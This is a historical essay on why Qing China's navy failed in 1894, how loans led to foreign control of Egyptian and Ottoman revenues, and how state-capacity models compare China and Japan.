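By 1888 Li was spending 1.77 million taels to maintain nine modern ships, but Rawlinson puts his average naval income between 1882 and 1891 at 1.2 million a year. That figure may not include some of the sums Chen later found, but Li was clearly short of money. In 1891 the Board of Revenue, the finance ministry, stopped all purchases of foreign ships, guns and machinery for two years to spend the savings elsewhere. The fleet's commander, Ding Ruchang, objected without success.

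About three months before the war, Li asked for 610,000 taels to buy 21 quick-firing guns from Krupp for his largest ships. The Board and the central naval office refused. He then used 200,000 taels from his maintenance budget to buy 12. According to China Daily's *Wrecked fleet provides clues to naval past* (2023), archaeologists who found shell fuses in the wreck of the cruiser *Laiyuan* concluded that the navy had added 120-millimetre guns to the ship before the war, as it had once asked permission to do.

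The fleet also earned money in the early 1890s by carrying passengers between northern ports on its gunboats. Travellers could buy tickets at the telegraph office. After the Yalu, foreign observers noticed that some ships' boilers had worn out. Rawlinson suspects that the passenger trade and careless upkeep were to blame.

Li did spend heavily on one part of maintenance, a dockyard for his battleships. In 1885 the only docks in the region that could take them were in Hong Kong and Yokohama, so he depended on a British colony or on Japan to clean and repair their hulls. He built the dockyard at Port Arthur for nearly 1.4 million taels. It repaired seven ships during the war before the Japanese army captured it.

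### Four fleets and no navy

In 1884 a French squadron destroyed most of the Fuzhou fleet in about fifteen minutes, at anchor beside the yard that had built much of it. Li Hongzhang had sent only two of the ships that Fuzhou asked for, and then called them back north. Ten years later the southern officers mostly stayed out of his war with Japan, which Elman calls their revenge.

The court had tried to prevent a repetition by setting up a central naval office, the Naval Yamen, in 1885 under Prince Chun, the emperor's father. The prince was enthusiastic about the navy, but his office never controlled it. In 1887 the governor-general in Guangdong ordered eight gunboats from Fuzhou without the approval that the new rules required, and he was not punished. The fleets held joint exercises, but in 1894 nobody, including Li, could order them to fight together.

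Ding had little freedom to use even the ships he had. After the first defeats, the court forbade him to sail east of the tip of the Shandong peninsula, which left the waters off Korea to the Japanese. The American naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan, whom Rhodes quotes, described him as a commander constrained by men far away.

Discipline inside the fleet was uneven too. One British observer claimed that ships went to war with half their crews but drew pay for full crews. Nine of the twelve Chinese captains at the Yalu had graduated from Fuzhou, so the fleet did use its trained men. Some observers called them cowards. Elman does not think cowardice decided the battle, and notes that the fleet had no courts martial, so it could not assign blame fairly afterwards. Without them, the navy also had no good way to learn from its mistakes.

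### Shells filled with cement

The best-known story about the war is that corrupt officials supplied the fleet with fake shells. The Japan Times (2015), citing the historian S. C. M. Paine, says that some contained cement or porcelain and others were the wrong calibre. Beijing Review (2014) gives the same account. Clarke, in an essay on the battle, traces another version, in which the shells were filled with sand, to a 1956 article by William Lockwood. Lockwood blamed Li's son-in-law, who ran the fleet's ordnance supply, and wrote that the fleet had fourteen shells per gun and that the two battleships had three shells in all for their 10-inch guns.

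Some of this cannot be right, because the Chinese fired 197 rounds from the battleships' eight 12-inch guns at the Yalu, or about 25 per gun.

There is slightly more evidence for the cement story. Elman accepts it and cites three Chinese shells that hit Japanese ships, one that struck the flagship *Matsushima* and two that passed through the *Saikyo*. But a shell can fail to explode for other reasons. About half of the 12-inch rounds the Chinese fired were solid shot, which contained no explosive, and these made up six of the ten hits. The *Saikyo* was a converted passenger liner, and a heavy shell could go through its thin sides without setting off the fuse. Naval Gazing's *Yalu River* describes two 12-inch hits on the *Matsushima*. One shell passed through without exploding, but the other wrecked a gun and started a fire, so at least some of the ammunition worked.

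Chinese archaeologists have challenged the story that the fleet's shells were filled with sand. Global Times' *Munitions found in shipwreck from First Sino-Japanese War* (2023) reports that divers recovered an unused 210-millimetre Krupp shell from the wreck of the cruiser *Jingyuan*. Wang Zebing, who led the excavation, said that the fleet's ammunition was advanced and that the finds counted against the rumours. However, the state-run newspaper does not report what was in this shell, and one shell cannot establish what was in the others.

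The evidence for old and scarce ammunition is better. McGiffin, who was there, called many of the shells "thirteen years old and condemned". If he was right, someone had inspected and rejected those shells, and the fleet took them to sea anyway. *Military Education in China, 1842-1895*, a 1978 account of the army and navy, also finds that the shells were too often faulty, although Chinese fire was fairly effective early in the battle.

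The way Li organized supply made such failures likely, whether or not anyone was stealing. He acknowledged in his 1888 regulations that Western navies gave this work to specialists, while in China officials did it alongside other jobs. The arsenals and ordnance offices that supplied the fleet all answered to Li, and he reported yearly to the central government. Anyone with a complaint about bad shells would therefore have had to take it to Li, who was responsible for buying them.

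### Did the Summer Palace sink the navy?

According to The Independent, Chinese schoolbooks teach that the Empress Dowager Cixi stole navy funds to renovate the marble boat, a lakeside palace pavilion, and that China lost the naval war as a result. There is good evidence that officials used the navy as a cover for palace spending. In 1886 Prince Chun had Li borrow 800,000 taels from foreign banks, with the stated purpose of funding a naval school on the palace lake. In 1889 provincial officials paid at least 2.2 million taels into a "naval defence" fund that was really for Cixi. A censor protested, and the court ordered the money returned. One governor-general's letters show that he got back a first payment but not a larger second one.

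The total is much less certain. Rawlinson collects estimates ranging from about 3 million taels of fleet money between 1889 and 1894 to at least 10 million. He also repeats, as hearsay, a claim that a palace eunuch diverted 90 percent of the navy's funds. He doubts that anyone will ever settle the figure.

Even the 10 million would not have closed the gap with Japan, since adding it to Chen's total would have given the north about 53 million taels against roughly 86 million for the Japanese navy. But smaller sums could have mattered a good deal in the last years before the war. At the lower estimate, the palace took about 500,000 taels a year, and fifteen months of that would have paid for all 21 guns Li asked for. Elman likewise concludes that the palace did not leave the navy with nothing, although a lack of money limited Li's plans.

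### The army had the weapons

*Testing the Self-Strengthening* (Fung 1996) found that the troops China sent into the early battles had weapons about as good as those of the Japanese. Historians had earlier blamed the defeats on land on China's failure to industrialize, which they thought had left its soldiers without modern arms. A Japanese soldier's diary even records engagements in which the Chinese were better armed. The garrison at Pyongyang was rumoured to have received cartridges that did not fit its rifles, but Fung thinks this can only have been a small problem, given how heavily the garrison fired.

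He also does not think the Chinese generals were incompetent in general, except for one whose troops looted Korean villages. He thinks Japan won on land because its officers and men were better trained and it had more troops at the major battles. Chinese soldiers were much worse shots, even with good rifles. The government had reformed only some of its units, and it sent in raw recruits as the war went on. One of the best-trained battalions, under Nie Shicheng, fought very well at first.

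Fung dismisses as a myth the idea that China could have won by using its whole army, because the Qing had no way to mobilize it. This weakens the case that China lost because it lacked factories, but not the case that it lost because it lacked state capacity, since a capable state can train soldiers and move them to where they have to fight.

### A lost war and a failed programme

After 1895 many people decided that thirty years of reform had been worthless. In 1880 John Fryer, an English missionary who translated many of the Jiangnan Arsenal's books, rejected the idea that English would become a universal language. In a letter of May 1895 he predicted that Chinese would decay and English would replace it as the empire's language of learning. He also reported in the letter that his translations were selling as fast as the printers could produce them.

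Elman argues that the defeat made China's substantial technical programme look like a failure in hindsight. Until the 1880s, European and Japanese observers generally thought Jiangnan and Fuzhou more advanced than Japan's Yokosuka yard. In 1872 Jiangnan built a warship with 1,800 horsepower and 26 guns. Yokosuka's largest wooden warships, completed fifteen years later, had 1,622 horsepower and 12 guns. The war was a poor test of either country's shipyards, since European yards had built many of the leading ships on both sides.

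This argument is convincing for the 1870s but weaker as a defence of the programme in 1894, because Elman's own figures show that the Chinese yards had fallen behind by then. Fuzhou had launched fifteen ships in under five years, but completed only nineteen in the next twenty-three. It was supposed to receive 600,000 taels a year from the local customs, but by 1895 it received less than 200,000. Its engineers knew how to build a modern warship, and in 1889 they launched the steel *Pingyuan*, but the government gave them too little money to build a good one. They had to scale down the design, and the ship could make only about 10 knots.

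The older account is closer to this than it sounds. *Military Education in China, 1842-1895* says the war exposed the "bankruptcy" of self-strengthening. But it blames the defeat at the Yalu more on command, communications, training and ammunition than on the ships, and it describes Chinese land units that foreign observers praised. Its judgement is fair if the programme was meant to defend China, but unfair to the engineers, translators and students, who had learned much of what their government asked them to learn.

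Among the causes that lay with the government, the evidence is strongest for irregular funding and divided command. Weak inspection is also a likely cause, but the evidence for it is limited to one eyewitness, a few reports of faulty shells and the way Li organized supply. The fleet's battleships were formidable when they arrived in the mid-1880s, but by 1894 the fleet was slow and short of quick-firing guns, largely because nobody had guaranteed the money to keep it up to date. The battleship *Zhenyuan* was still useful enough that the Japanese navy, which captured it at Weihaiwei, used it against the Russians at the battle of Tsushima in 1905.

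## How did borrowing to modernize cost Egypt and the Ottoman Empire control of their revenues?

Egypt began building a modern army and modern factories about fifty years before China did. Muhammad Ali, an Ottoman officer, became governor of Egypt in 1805 and ruled until 1849. Egypt remained an Ottoman province, but he ran it largely as he liked. He paid for his programme with money taken from Egyptian farmers rather than with foreign loans. Later rulers in Cairo and Istanbul borrowed from lenders in London and Paris, and by 1881 foreign creditors were taking a large share of both governments' revenue.

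### Muhammad Ali's factories

From 1812 the Egyptian state made itself the only buyer of wheat and rice, and soon of every commercial crop. It paid farmers little and sold their produce abroad at the world price. In 1835 it sold cotton for 2.75 times what it had paid. Panza and Williamson (2013), in *Did Muhammad Ali Foster Industrialization in Early 19th Century Egypt?*, put the average markup on exports at 176 percent. The profits helped pay for the army, the factories and new irrigation canals.

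The state's textile mills also got their cotton and flax at the low price. To estimate how much this helped them, Panza and Williamson start from the world price of these fibres, which was on average 136 percent above what the state paid. At one Egyptian factory, raw cotton made up 58.5 percent of the cost of yarn. The subsidy was therefore worth:

0.585 × 1.36 ≈ 0.80

A foreign mill with the same other costs would have paid 80 percent more to make the same yarn, assuming the factory's accounts valued cotton at the state's low price. Muhammad Ali also kept out foreign cloth. The tariff on British cloth was only 3 percent, so his officials stamped Egyptian cloth and had orders to punish anyone found with unstamped cloth.

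By the 1830s Egypt had nearly 30 spinning mills employing between 15,000 and 20,000 people. In 1834 it tied with Spain for fifth in the world in spindles per head. Egyptian carpenters and smiths built many of the machines themselves under French technicians. But Panza and Williamson accept that Muhammad Ali often put incompetent army officers in charge and that the mills maintained their equipment poorly. An English visitor estimated that the mills wasted half their raw cotton. Panza and Williamson reply that waste can make sense where cotton is cheap. That is a fair point about the cotton, but it doesn't justify the poor maintenance.

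Panza and Williamson judge Muhammad Ali's industrial policy a success because world prices discouraged industry, and they think Egyptian industry would have disappeared without his help. During his rule, the price of Egypt's exports rose by 4.9 percent a year relative to the price of its imports, which made it increasingly attractive to grow crops for export and buy British cloth. The historian David Landes, whom they quote, called the same effort "a project that was doomed from the start". The judgements differ partly because Panza and Williamson ask only whether the policies increased industry, not whether the result justified the burden on Egyptians. By their own figures, the amount of wheat that a factory wage could buy fell by 44 percent between 1812 and 1835, although wheat prices swung widely in between.

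The factories also improved Egyptian workers' skills less than their number suggests. In *The Reluctant Transformation*, Saleh (2015) used nineteenth-century censuses to study state industry between 1805 and 1882. The first wave of factories lowered skills among Muslims and raised them among Christians, who already had an advantage. A second wave raised skills in both groups. Muhammad Ali had closed private workshops in the towns and forced their craftsmen into state factories, which may explain part of the early loss. During the first wave, Egypt was adopting machinery while many of its workers were becoming less skilled, which left it poorly placed to absorb the technology.

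The decline began around 1840. In 1838, Britain and the Ottoman Empire had signed a commercial treaty that banned monopolies throughout the empire, including Egypt, though Muhammad Ali kept his for a time. In 1840, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia forced his army out of Syria, and the settlement of 1841 limited the army to 18,000 men.

The effects of the treaty are hard to separate from those of the defeat, because Muhammad Ali might have kept ignoring the treaty if he had won. The ban on monopolies probably did more damage than the low tariff. Panza and Williamson think the cotton subsidy alone was large enough to make Egyptian mills competitive, but the state could provide it only because it controlled the cotton trade. The smaller army also needed fewer uniforms, which only the state's factories had been allowed to supply. Panza and Williamson attribute the retreat to hunger and political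 discontent inside Egypt as well as to the treaty. A system that depended on underpaid farmers and conscripted craftsmen might not have lasted anyway.

### How a discounted loan worked

A government borrowed abroad by selling bonds. Each bond promised a fixed payment every year and its face value at the end of its term. Investors who doubted the promise would pay less than the face value.

Take an invented bond with a face value of £100 that pays 7 percent, or £7 a year. If investors will give only £60 for it, the government's yearly interest cost is:

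£7 ÷ £60 ≈ 11.7 percent

The government must also repay £100, although it received only £60. If it repays after thirty years, the extra £40 adds little to the annual cost, which is about 12 percent. If it repays after ten years, the annual cost is about 15 percent.

Some Ottoman bonds fell due much sooner than that. Stolz (2021), in *‘Impossible to provide an accurate estimate’*, describes how some firms selling them attracted buyers with regular draws, which usually began in the first year. The government had to redeem the winning bonds at once at full face value. If the invented bond won after one year, the government would have received £60 and paid back £107.

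Suppose the government needs £6 million for a railway. It has to issue £10 million of these bonds and pay £700,000 a year in interest. To reassure investors, it pledges the customs duties of its main port, so it can no longer count on that money to pay its officials. If revenue falls short, it can borrow to pay the interest. By then investors may offer only £50 for each bond, so to raise £700,000 it must issue another £1.4 million of bonds, which adds £98,000 to its annual interest bill. This increases its debt without paying for anything new. When nobody will lend to it any more, it defaults, which means it stops paying what it owes.

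After a default, creditors wanted someone other than the debtor to handle the money. Tunisia suspended its debt payments in 1866–67, and pressure from the creditors' governments led to one of the first financial control commissions. These commissions represented foreign creditors and supervised or collected part of a debtor state's revenue. Bay (2024), in *Mısır’da İflas ve Finansal Kontrol*, dates Tunisia's commission to 1868. Its members were creditors' representatives, two Tunisian officials and a French finance inspector, and it was responsible for collecting all of Tunisia's revenue, drawing up the budget and paying the debts. France occupied the country in 1881.

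### Egypt under Ismail

Under Muhammad Ali's grandson Ismail, who ruled Egypt from 1863 to 1879, workers dug 112 canals totalling 13,440 kilometres and laid 480 kilometres of railway and 8,000 kilometres of telegraph line. These figures come from Country Studies' *Khedive Ismail, 1863-79*, part of a US Library of Congress handbook. Farmers brought another 506,000 hectares under cultivation, and both revenue and exports grew greatly.

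Ismail's debts grew much faster. According to Bay, Egypt owed £3.3 million when he came to power and £95.8 million in 1875. His income depended on cotton, whose price soared during the American Civil War and then fell. He also spent heavily on winning more independence from Istanbul. He raised Egypt's yearly payment to the sultan from £175,000 to £400,000 in return for the right to pass the throne to his eldest son. In 1872, after paying large bribes to Ottoman officials, he got permission to borrow without consulting the Ottoman government.

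British administrators later blamed the crisis on Ismail's extravagance. Journalists and American consuls answered that much of the money had gone into infrastructure, that his uncle Said had left him with debts and an expensive Suez Canal agreement, and that European bankers had charged extortionate interest. There is evidence for both views. In 1868 Ismail borrowed £11.9 million and promised not to borrow again for five years, but he took new loans in 1870 and 1872, and bankers were willing to lend.

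In 1873 Khedive Ismail borrowed £32 million at 7 percent to pay off about £28 million of short-term debt. This loan would have cost Egypt £77 million over its thirty-year term. By 1875 Egypt's revenue was £9.2 million a year. Administration and payments on three of the foreign loans took £7.7 million of that, which left too little for the remaining short-term debt.

In October 1875 the Ottoman government defaulted on its debts, and lenders became warier of Egypt too. Ismail sold his shares in the Suez Canal Company to the British government for £4 million, but this covered only his most urgent payments for the year. He also asked Britain for two financial experts to work inside his finance ministry, hoping this would reassure lenders.

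Japan was employing foreign experts on similar terms, but it had sounder finances and did not need their governments' approval to borrow. Britain responded to Ismail by sending a member of Parliament, Stephen Cave, who asked to see all the accounts. Ismail feared that if he opened his books to one power, he would have to open them to others, and that an international commission would follow. But European bankers refused to lend until they had seen Cave's report, so Ismail reluctantly handed over the records. France and Italy soon pressed to send their own missions.

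Cave concluded that Egypt could pay its debts if it had enough time, but the creditors would not wait. Ismail declared a default in April 1876, and a debt commission led by France, Italy and Austria, the Caisse de la Dette Publique, was set up on 2 May. Britain did not send a representative until 1877. A further agreement installed one British and one French controller. Revenue from Egypt's most productive provinces now went straight to the commission, and by 1877 debt payments took more than 60 percent of all Egyptian revenue, according to Country Studies.

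The creditors' governments then asked for more. A commission of inquiry in 1878 could summon any Egyptian official and demand any record. It recommended limiting Ismail's powers, and he had to accept a cabinet with two European ministers. Many other Europeans took well-paid government jobs, including thirty British officers in the land survey. Meanwhile, the government put 2,500 army officers on half pay, and some of them occupied the finance ministry in protest. In April 1879 Ismail used the discontent to dismiss the European ministers. Britain and France persuaded the sultan to depose him as khedive, and Ismail received the news by telegram on 26 June.

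Under his son Tawfiq, the Law of Liquidation of July 1880 limited the government to half of its revenue and gave the rest to the debt commission. Egypt still had a ruler, a cabinet and an army, but it could not decide how to spend half of its money.

It also weakened the government at home. Army officers under Colonel Ahmad Urabi joined landowners, merchants and religious scholars in a movement against foreign control, and by early 1882 Urabi was minister of war. In July the British fleet bombarded Alexandria. A British army of 20,000 landed in August, defeated Urabi on 13 September and began an occupation that lasted more than seventy years.

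Britain occupied Egypt partly to protect the Suez Canal, its route to India, so debt does not fully explain the occupation. The debt had brought European officials into Egypt's government, and Britain sent an army when Egyptians tried to remove them. In *Political Control and Military Conquest* (2015), Tunçer treats Egypt as an exception among the states under international financial control, because that control led to de facto colonization there amid imperial rivalry.

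### Ottoman loans and unreliable accounts

Ottoman statesmen knew the risk of foreign debt before they took any on. In 1850 the grand vizier, the sultan's chief minister, agreed to a foreign loan of 55 million francs. He lost his post soon afterwards, and the government cancelled the contract because it feared foreign interference. It continued to borrow from the Galata bankers, financiers in Istanbul who usually charged between 12 and 18 percent interest.

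The Crimean War of 1853–56 against Russia changed this. In 1854 the government borrowed £3 million in London at an effective cost of 7.9 percent a year, well below the local rate. Many later loans replaced expensive short-term debts with cheaper long-term ones. Birdal, in *The Political Economy of Ottoman Public Debt*, therefore disagrees with historians who think European powers pushed the empire into debt. Ottoman officials complained that Europe would not lend to them often enough.

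The prices of four loans, which Birdal gives, show how quickly investors lost confidence.

| Year | Price of a £100 bond | Yearly cost | What supported the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1854 | £80 | 7.9% | Egypt's yearly payment to the sultan |
| 1855 | £102.60 | About 4% | The same payment, some customs duties, and a British and French guarantee |
| 1860 | £62.50 | 9.6% | Pledged Ottoman revenue |
| 1874 | £43.50 | 11.5% | No specific revenue |

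Investors wanted specific pledges because they could not trust the treasury's accounts. The treasury could not trust those accounts either. Provincial officials understated their revenue and overstated their spending so that Istanbul would demand less from them. Ministers short of cash paid bills with orders payable from the revenue of distant provinces, which left even the finance ministry unable to estimate total spending. The empire had no audit department until 1880.

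Two British investigators, Lord Hobart and a Mr Foster, reported in 1862 that the Ottoman government had no way of obtaining accurate figures for its income and expenditure. According to *Ottoman State Finance*, a study of the years 1859–63, the two men treated paper money as the immediate problem and underestimated the deficits, which were already large enough to create a high risk of insolvency. Their conclusions supported a new loan.

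Weak tax collection was only part of the Ottoman state's problem. *The economic policy of the Ottoman Empire (1876-1922)* (Ecchia, 2010) reports that state revenue rose from 4.3 percent of national income in the early 1840s to 10 percent in the early 1880s, mostly through better collection. The state's ability to account for money and control spending seems to have improved much less. Treaties also prevented it from freely increasing import duties or creating state monopolies beyond salt and tobacco, and exempted foreign residents from direct taxes, except on real estate, unless their governments agreed.

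The Ottoman government pledged its customs duties, sheep tax, tobacco revenue and copper mines as security for loans, some of them more than once. A European newspaper compared this to a ruined family pawning its valuables. By 1874 the Galata bankers would not lend to the government even at 25 percent interest. To raise one more foreign loan, the government agreed to let the Imperial Ottoman Bank, which British and French investors owned, collect its taxes and make its payments. The bank had too few provincial branches to do this, and the plan never fully took effect.

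An international financial crisis that began in 1873 had made foreign loans harder to get, and in 1875 the Ottoman government also faced poor harvests and a revolt in the Balkans. That October it announced it would pay only half of the interest it owed, and in April 1876 it stopped nearly all payments. Debt charges had reached more than half of its regular revenue.

### From default to the Public Debt Administration

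Creditors could not agree on how much the empire owed. The face value of the bonds was easy to find, but it was much more than the government had received. In 1876 Haim Guedalla, an investor, published calculations that treated an 1858 loan as ordinary borrowing at 6 percent. On that basis the government owed £73,605, compared with the £3.7 million it had contracted to pay. But Stolz points out that Guedalla held other Ottoman bonds, and that his figures weakened the claims of investors competing with him for repayment. Nobody was offering the government unsecured loans at 6 percent either. The figures still help show how much of the debt came from discounts and interest.

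The creditors' divisions helped the Ottoman government keep borrowing. Egypt's yearly tribute went directly to the Bank of England, where it secured three of the loans. When Russia invaded in 1877, investors in two of these loans accepted lower interest, and the government used the savings to support a new war loan. It also borrowed from the Galata bankers. In 1879 it gave them and the Imperial Ottoman Bank the right to collect six revenues: salt, tobacco, spirits, stamps, and local taxes on silk and fish. The first creditors to take over Ottoman taxes were therefore mostly based in Istanbul. European bondholders protested because the government had already pledged some of this revenue to them.

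By then the empire had lost the war with Russia. At the Congress of Berlin in 1878, the European powers recommended an international financial commission whose members they would appoint. To avoid that, the Ottoman government negotiated with the bondholders directly. In December 1881 the two sides reduced £252.8 million of defaulted debt to £106.4 million. In return, the government gave up several revenues, including the six that the local bankers had been collecting, until it had repaid the debt.

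The new Ottoman Public Debt Administration collected this money and paid it to the creditors. Most of its staff were Ottoman subjects, but they worked under a council that mainly represented European bondholders. Stolz says the administration controlled more than a quarter of state revenue, while Birdal puts the share at more than a third.

The Ottoman government was used to having others collect its taxes, since it had long sold that right to private contractors called tax farmers. The sultan could also let others take the blame for unpopular charges. From 1883 a foreign company ran the tobacco monopoly on the debt administration's behalf, and tobacco growers protested against the company's officials instead of against him.

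### What did the borrowed money pay for?

No reliable accounts show exactly how either government split its loans between technology, war, deficits and old debts. Ecchia finds that Ottoman loans went mostly to the military and existing debt. The loans of 1854 and 1855 helped to pay for the Crimean War, one in 1862 funded the replacement of depreciating paper money, and most of the £40 million loan of 1874 was meant to repay short-term debts. One large exception was a lottery loan that the government raised in the early 1870s to build railways in the Balkans.

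"Borrowing to modernize" describes Egypt better than the Ottoman Empire, where much of the borrowing paid for war and the government's running costs. Egypt probably spent a larger share of its loans on productive technology, since Ismail built extensive canals and railways. But a third of Egypt's debt in 1875 came from the £32 million loan he took in 1873 to repay earlier borrowing. Some of that earlier borrowing may have paid for canals, so it is unclear exactly how much of the debt funded modernization.

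Some Ottoman military spending bought modern technology, but most of that technology came from abroad. Birdal counts imported military goods among the unproductive uses of the loans in the 1860s. The empire could still import weapons after its bankruptcy. Germany supplied all of the Ottoman army's modern infantry weapons between 1887 and 1903, according to Bennett's *A call for arms! supplying the sultan's army, 1916-1918* (2021). Insight Turkey's review describes how Ottoman pashas, German military advisers and even the Kaiser took part in lobbying for German arms contracts. In 1916, the Ottoman government was still asking Germany for its latest rifles.

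### Cheaper credit under foreign control

The Ottoman government did benefit greatly from the Public Debt Administration. It could borrow again on better terms because lenders trusted the body that would collect their money. *Leveraging Foreign Control*, a chapter on the default and its aftermath, argues that this worked because the government was willing and able to cooperate, and finds that cooperation gave it cheap foreign capital and helped it contain powerful local figures. Tunçer (2015), in *Fiscal Control and Political Cooperation*, emphasizes that the Ottoman government, unlike Egypt's, never lost its political sovereignty to foreign powers.

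Birdal also credits the administration with bringing new technology and higher productivity to the industries it controlled. The administration gave the empire some of the fiscal capacity that the finance ministry had lacked, but its council answered first to the bondholders, so the government could not freely redirect this capacity to its own needs. The administration's interests sometimes matched the government's, since a more prosperous empire could pay more easily, but not always. The tobacco monopoly, for example, drove cigarette makers to emigrate to Egypt, where they helped build a new industry.

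Cheaper credit also made it easier to remain in debt. Ecchia finds that each new loan required the government to hand over more revenue as security. Just before the First World War, nearly 30 percent of Ottoman spending went to the foreign debt and close to 40 percent to the military. The government founded an Agricultural Bank in the 1880s, intending its profits to fund farm reforms, but repeatedly borrowed those profits to pay more urgent bills.

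## Was weak state capacity the cause, or a symptom of something else?

Weak state capacity accompanied failure in Egypt, the Ottoman Empire and China, but it may not have caused it. The size of the country, the beliefs of its rulers or the politics of its army might have produced both the weak capacity and the failure.

The capacity explanation implies that Qing China's arsenals and fleet would have served it much better if the state in 1870 had been able to tax, staff and inspect as well as Japan could by 1890, with everything else the same. Nobody can run that experiment, but historians can check three of the explanation's other implications. The gap in capacity should appear before the gap in results. Failures should occur where money, staff or inspection ran short, as they did when the Beiyang Fleet could not get its new guns. States with little capacity should rarely do well.

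### Distance and taxes before 1850

The gap between China and Japan did open early. In *Asia's Little Divergence*, Sng and Moriguchi (2014) estimate that just before the Opium War of 1839–42, state revenue was at most 2 percent of national income in China and more than 15 percent in the part of Japan that the Tokugawa shogunate ruled directly. Both figures assume that people earned only enough grain to live on, which makes both shares look too high, but the gap between them is more reliable than either number.

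Sng and Moriguchi explain the gap by distance. A ruler needs officials to collect taxes, and those officials can add an illegal surcharge and keep it. Peasants will put up with a certain total burden before they revolt, so the ruler has to keep to this limit:

official tax rate + illegal surcharge ≤ what peasants will tolerate

The ruler audits officials at random, but the share he can audit shrinks as the number of regions grows. Officials in a large state therefore steal more, and its ruler must tax less to avoid a revolt. China had about 1,500 county magistrates, who reported through prefectures and provinces. The shogunate had 40 or 50, who reported directly to the shogun's cabinet. Both governments invited petitions against corrupt officials, but two Chinese emperors backed away from the idea when they received far more complaints than they could investigate. Chinese magistrates in the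 early nineteenth century collected an estimated 45 million taels a year outside the law, more than the roughly 40 million taels of tax silver that reached the state.

In this model, economic growth can make a large state poorer, because there is more to steal but auditing does not increase. China's tax revenue did peak in the first half of the eighteenth century and then fell, while its population kept growing. The shogunate's revenue rose and then levelled off, as did its population.

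Other historians attribute China's low taxes to long periods of peace or to the Confucian ideal of light government. Sng and Moriguchi reply that Tokugawa Japan had both. They also compare regions within each country. As they expected, the Qing collected more near Beijing, and some of the smaller Japanese domains taxed harvests at higher official rates than the shogunate did. These comparisons are useful because culture varies less within a country than between countries.

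China's state had not always been weaker than Japan's, though. In 1751 its public granaries held 0.065 koku of grain per person (a koku is roughly enough rice to feed one person for a year), compared with less than 0.038 in the shogunate's lands. By 1843 the Chinese figure had fallen to 0.030 and the Japanese figure had risen to 0.046.

The timing is consistent with weak capacity being a cause, since the fiscal gap existed before either country bought a steamship. But Sng and Moriguchi only conjecture that the gap affected later modernization, and they treat capacity as a result of geography. Capacity could still be a cause. China's size did not by itself stop anyone from buying quick-firing guns, so geography must have affected modernization through something else, which could have been weak capacity.

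### A country as a line

Japan's high taxes went to some 260 separate domains before 1868, so they do not explain why Japan united. *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018) uses a model to explain why Japan centralized under Western pressure while China, which had been centralized for centuries, decentralized.

The model represents a country as a straight line of length χ, with taxpayers spread evenly along it and a taxable income of y per unit of length. Enemies may attack from one end or both. An attack does damage Λ at the border, and the damage falls by α with each unit of distance inland. The government chooses a base and builds state capacity M there, which falls by β with each unit of distance from the base. It stops an attack where its remaining capacity matches the remaining damage. People accept a short unprotected stretch, up to length δ, but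 if a longer stretch is exposed, they revolt and the government falls.

What the government has left after paying for its capacity is:

V = χy − m₀ − θM²

Here m₀ is the fixed cost of having a government, and θ scales the cost of state capacity, M. Because M is squared, doubling capacity quadruples that cost.

If a serious threat comes from one side only, the government puts its base near that border and needs:

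M = Λ − αδ

The length of the country does not appear in this formula. A longer country has more taxpayers to share the same defence bill, so one government is better than two. Koyama and colleagues think this describes China when its main enemies were the nomads of the northern steppe, and that it explains why China's capital and much of its administration were in the north.

If serious threats come from both sides, a single government moves its base towards the middle and needs:

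M = Λ − αδ + β(χ/2 − δ)

(If the threats differ in size, Λ is their average.) The added term is the capacity that the government loses between its base and the borders. This loss grows with the length of the country, and its cost grows with the square of the length. Two governments, each guarding one border, avoid this loss, but each can tax only half the country, and together they pay the fixed cost twice.

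Koyama and colleagues illustrate this with a China of 18 units, for its provinces, and a Japan of 2, for its two main regions. They set y and m₀ at 10, θ at 0.1, α at 4, β at 8 and δ at 0.4. Suppose that Japan faces a threat of 5 from each side, and that China faces 20 from the north and 5 from the sea. Net revenue is then:

| | One government | Two governments, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 3.3 | −2.3 |
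| China | −465 | 125 |

Japan can pay for its defence only if it unites, while China has to split into smaller states to do so. A country much smaller than Japan cannot pay for its defence whether it unites or divides. Koyama and colleagues place Korea, Vietnam and Sulu (a sultanate in what is now the southern Philippines) in this group.

The model also covers reform. A land survey or a school law creates losers, so a government can impose it only where it has some capacity. A united Japan has capacity everywhere because it needs it for defence. In the example, the government guarding China's northern border rules nine provinces, but its capacity extends less than three provinces inland. It would have to pay for more capacity to reform the rest, and its officials could reasonably disagree about whether the gain was worth the cost.

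Much of the history fits. In 1874 senior Chinese officials argued over whether to defend the land frontier or the coast first. Provinces kept much of a new tax on goods in transit, and the central government did not know how much money they had. Between 1903 and 1908 the state's reported silver income rose from 105 million taels to 235 million, as coming reforms encouraged provinces to declare revenue they had hidden.

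Ordinary people resisted reform in both countries. In parts of Japan a rumour spread that the government was taking people's blood and sending it to foreigners along the telegraph wires. The Meiji government crushed risings of as many as 100,000 farmers, but it also cut the land tax from 3 to 2.5 percent in 1877. China's first working railway was torn up that same year amid local unrest.

The numerical example is less informative than it looks because half of Japan earns exactly 10 and costs exactly 10 to govern, so any serious threat bankrupts it. Koyama and colleagues say they chose values that keep net revenue close to zero. The model's general result that longer countries have more reason to divide does not depend on these values, but Japan's classification as short does. Russia is also a problem for the model because it was larger than China and had enemies on several sides, yet it stayed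 centralized through the decades in which China decentralized. Koyama and colleagues cite Russia's collapse in 1917 as support, but that came in the middle of a world war.

The model also assumes that the loss of capacity over distance is fixed, but telegraphs and railways reduced it. With the other numbers unchanged, a united China in the example could cover its costs once β fell from 8 to about 3.5, and below about 1.2 it would do better united than divided. The real gain would have been smaller, because steam power also helped attackers reach further inland. Still, the Qing could have reduced the geographical obstacle by adopting these technologies, though they had to build the lines across the provinces where they had least control.

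Koyama and colleagues say they explain what leaders chose, not whether it worked. If geography alone explained success, two programmes in the same country would do equally well however the state funded and supervised them. The Fuzhou shipyard suggests otherwise, since it built far fewer ships a year once its money ran out, even though China's size had not changed.

### Did rulers see a need to change?

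Haym and Motin start from the opposite premise, that the Chinese state initially penetrated its society far more deeply than Japan's did. This is hard to reconcile with Sng and Moriguchi's tax figures, but the two descriptions can both be right. Japan had many small governments that taxed heavily and almost no central government, while China had a strong central hierarchy with little presence in its villages.

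They argue that the obstacle in China was past success. "Embeddedness" is their word for how firmly old practices are fixed in a state, and they argue that it grows the longer a country has been the dominant power in its region. China had been dominant for centuries, so its rulers and officials trusted what had worked before, while Japan's leaders had less to defend because their country had long been weak. If this is right, we would expect Chinese leaders to have played down the need for reform for decades and Japanese leaders to have accepted it within a few years.

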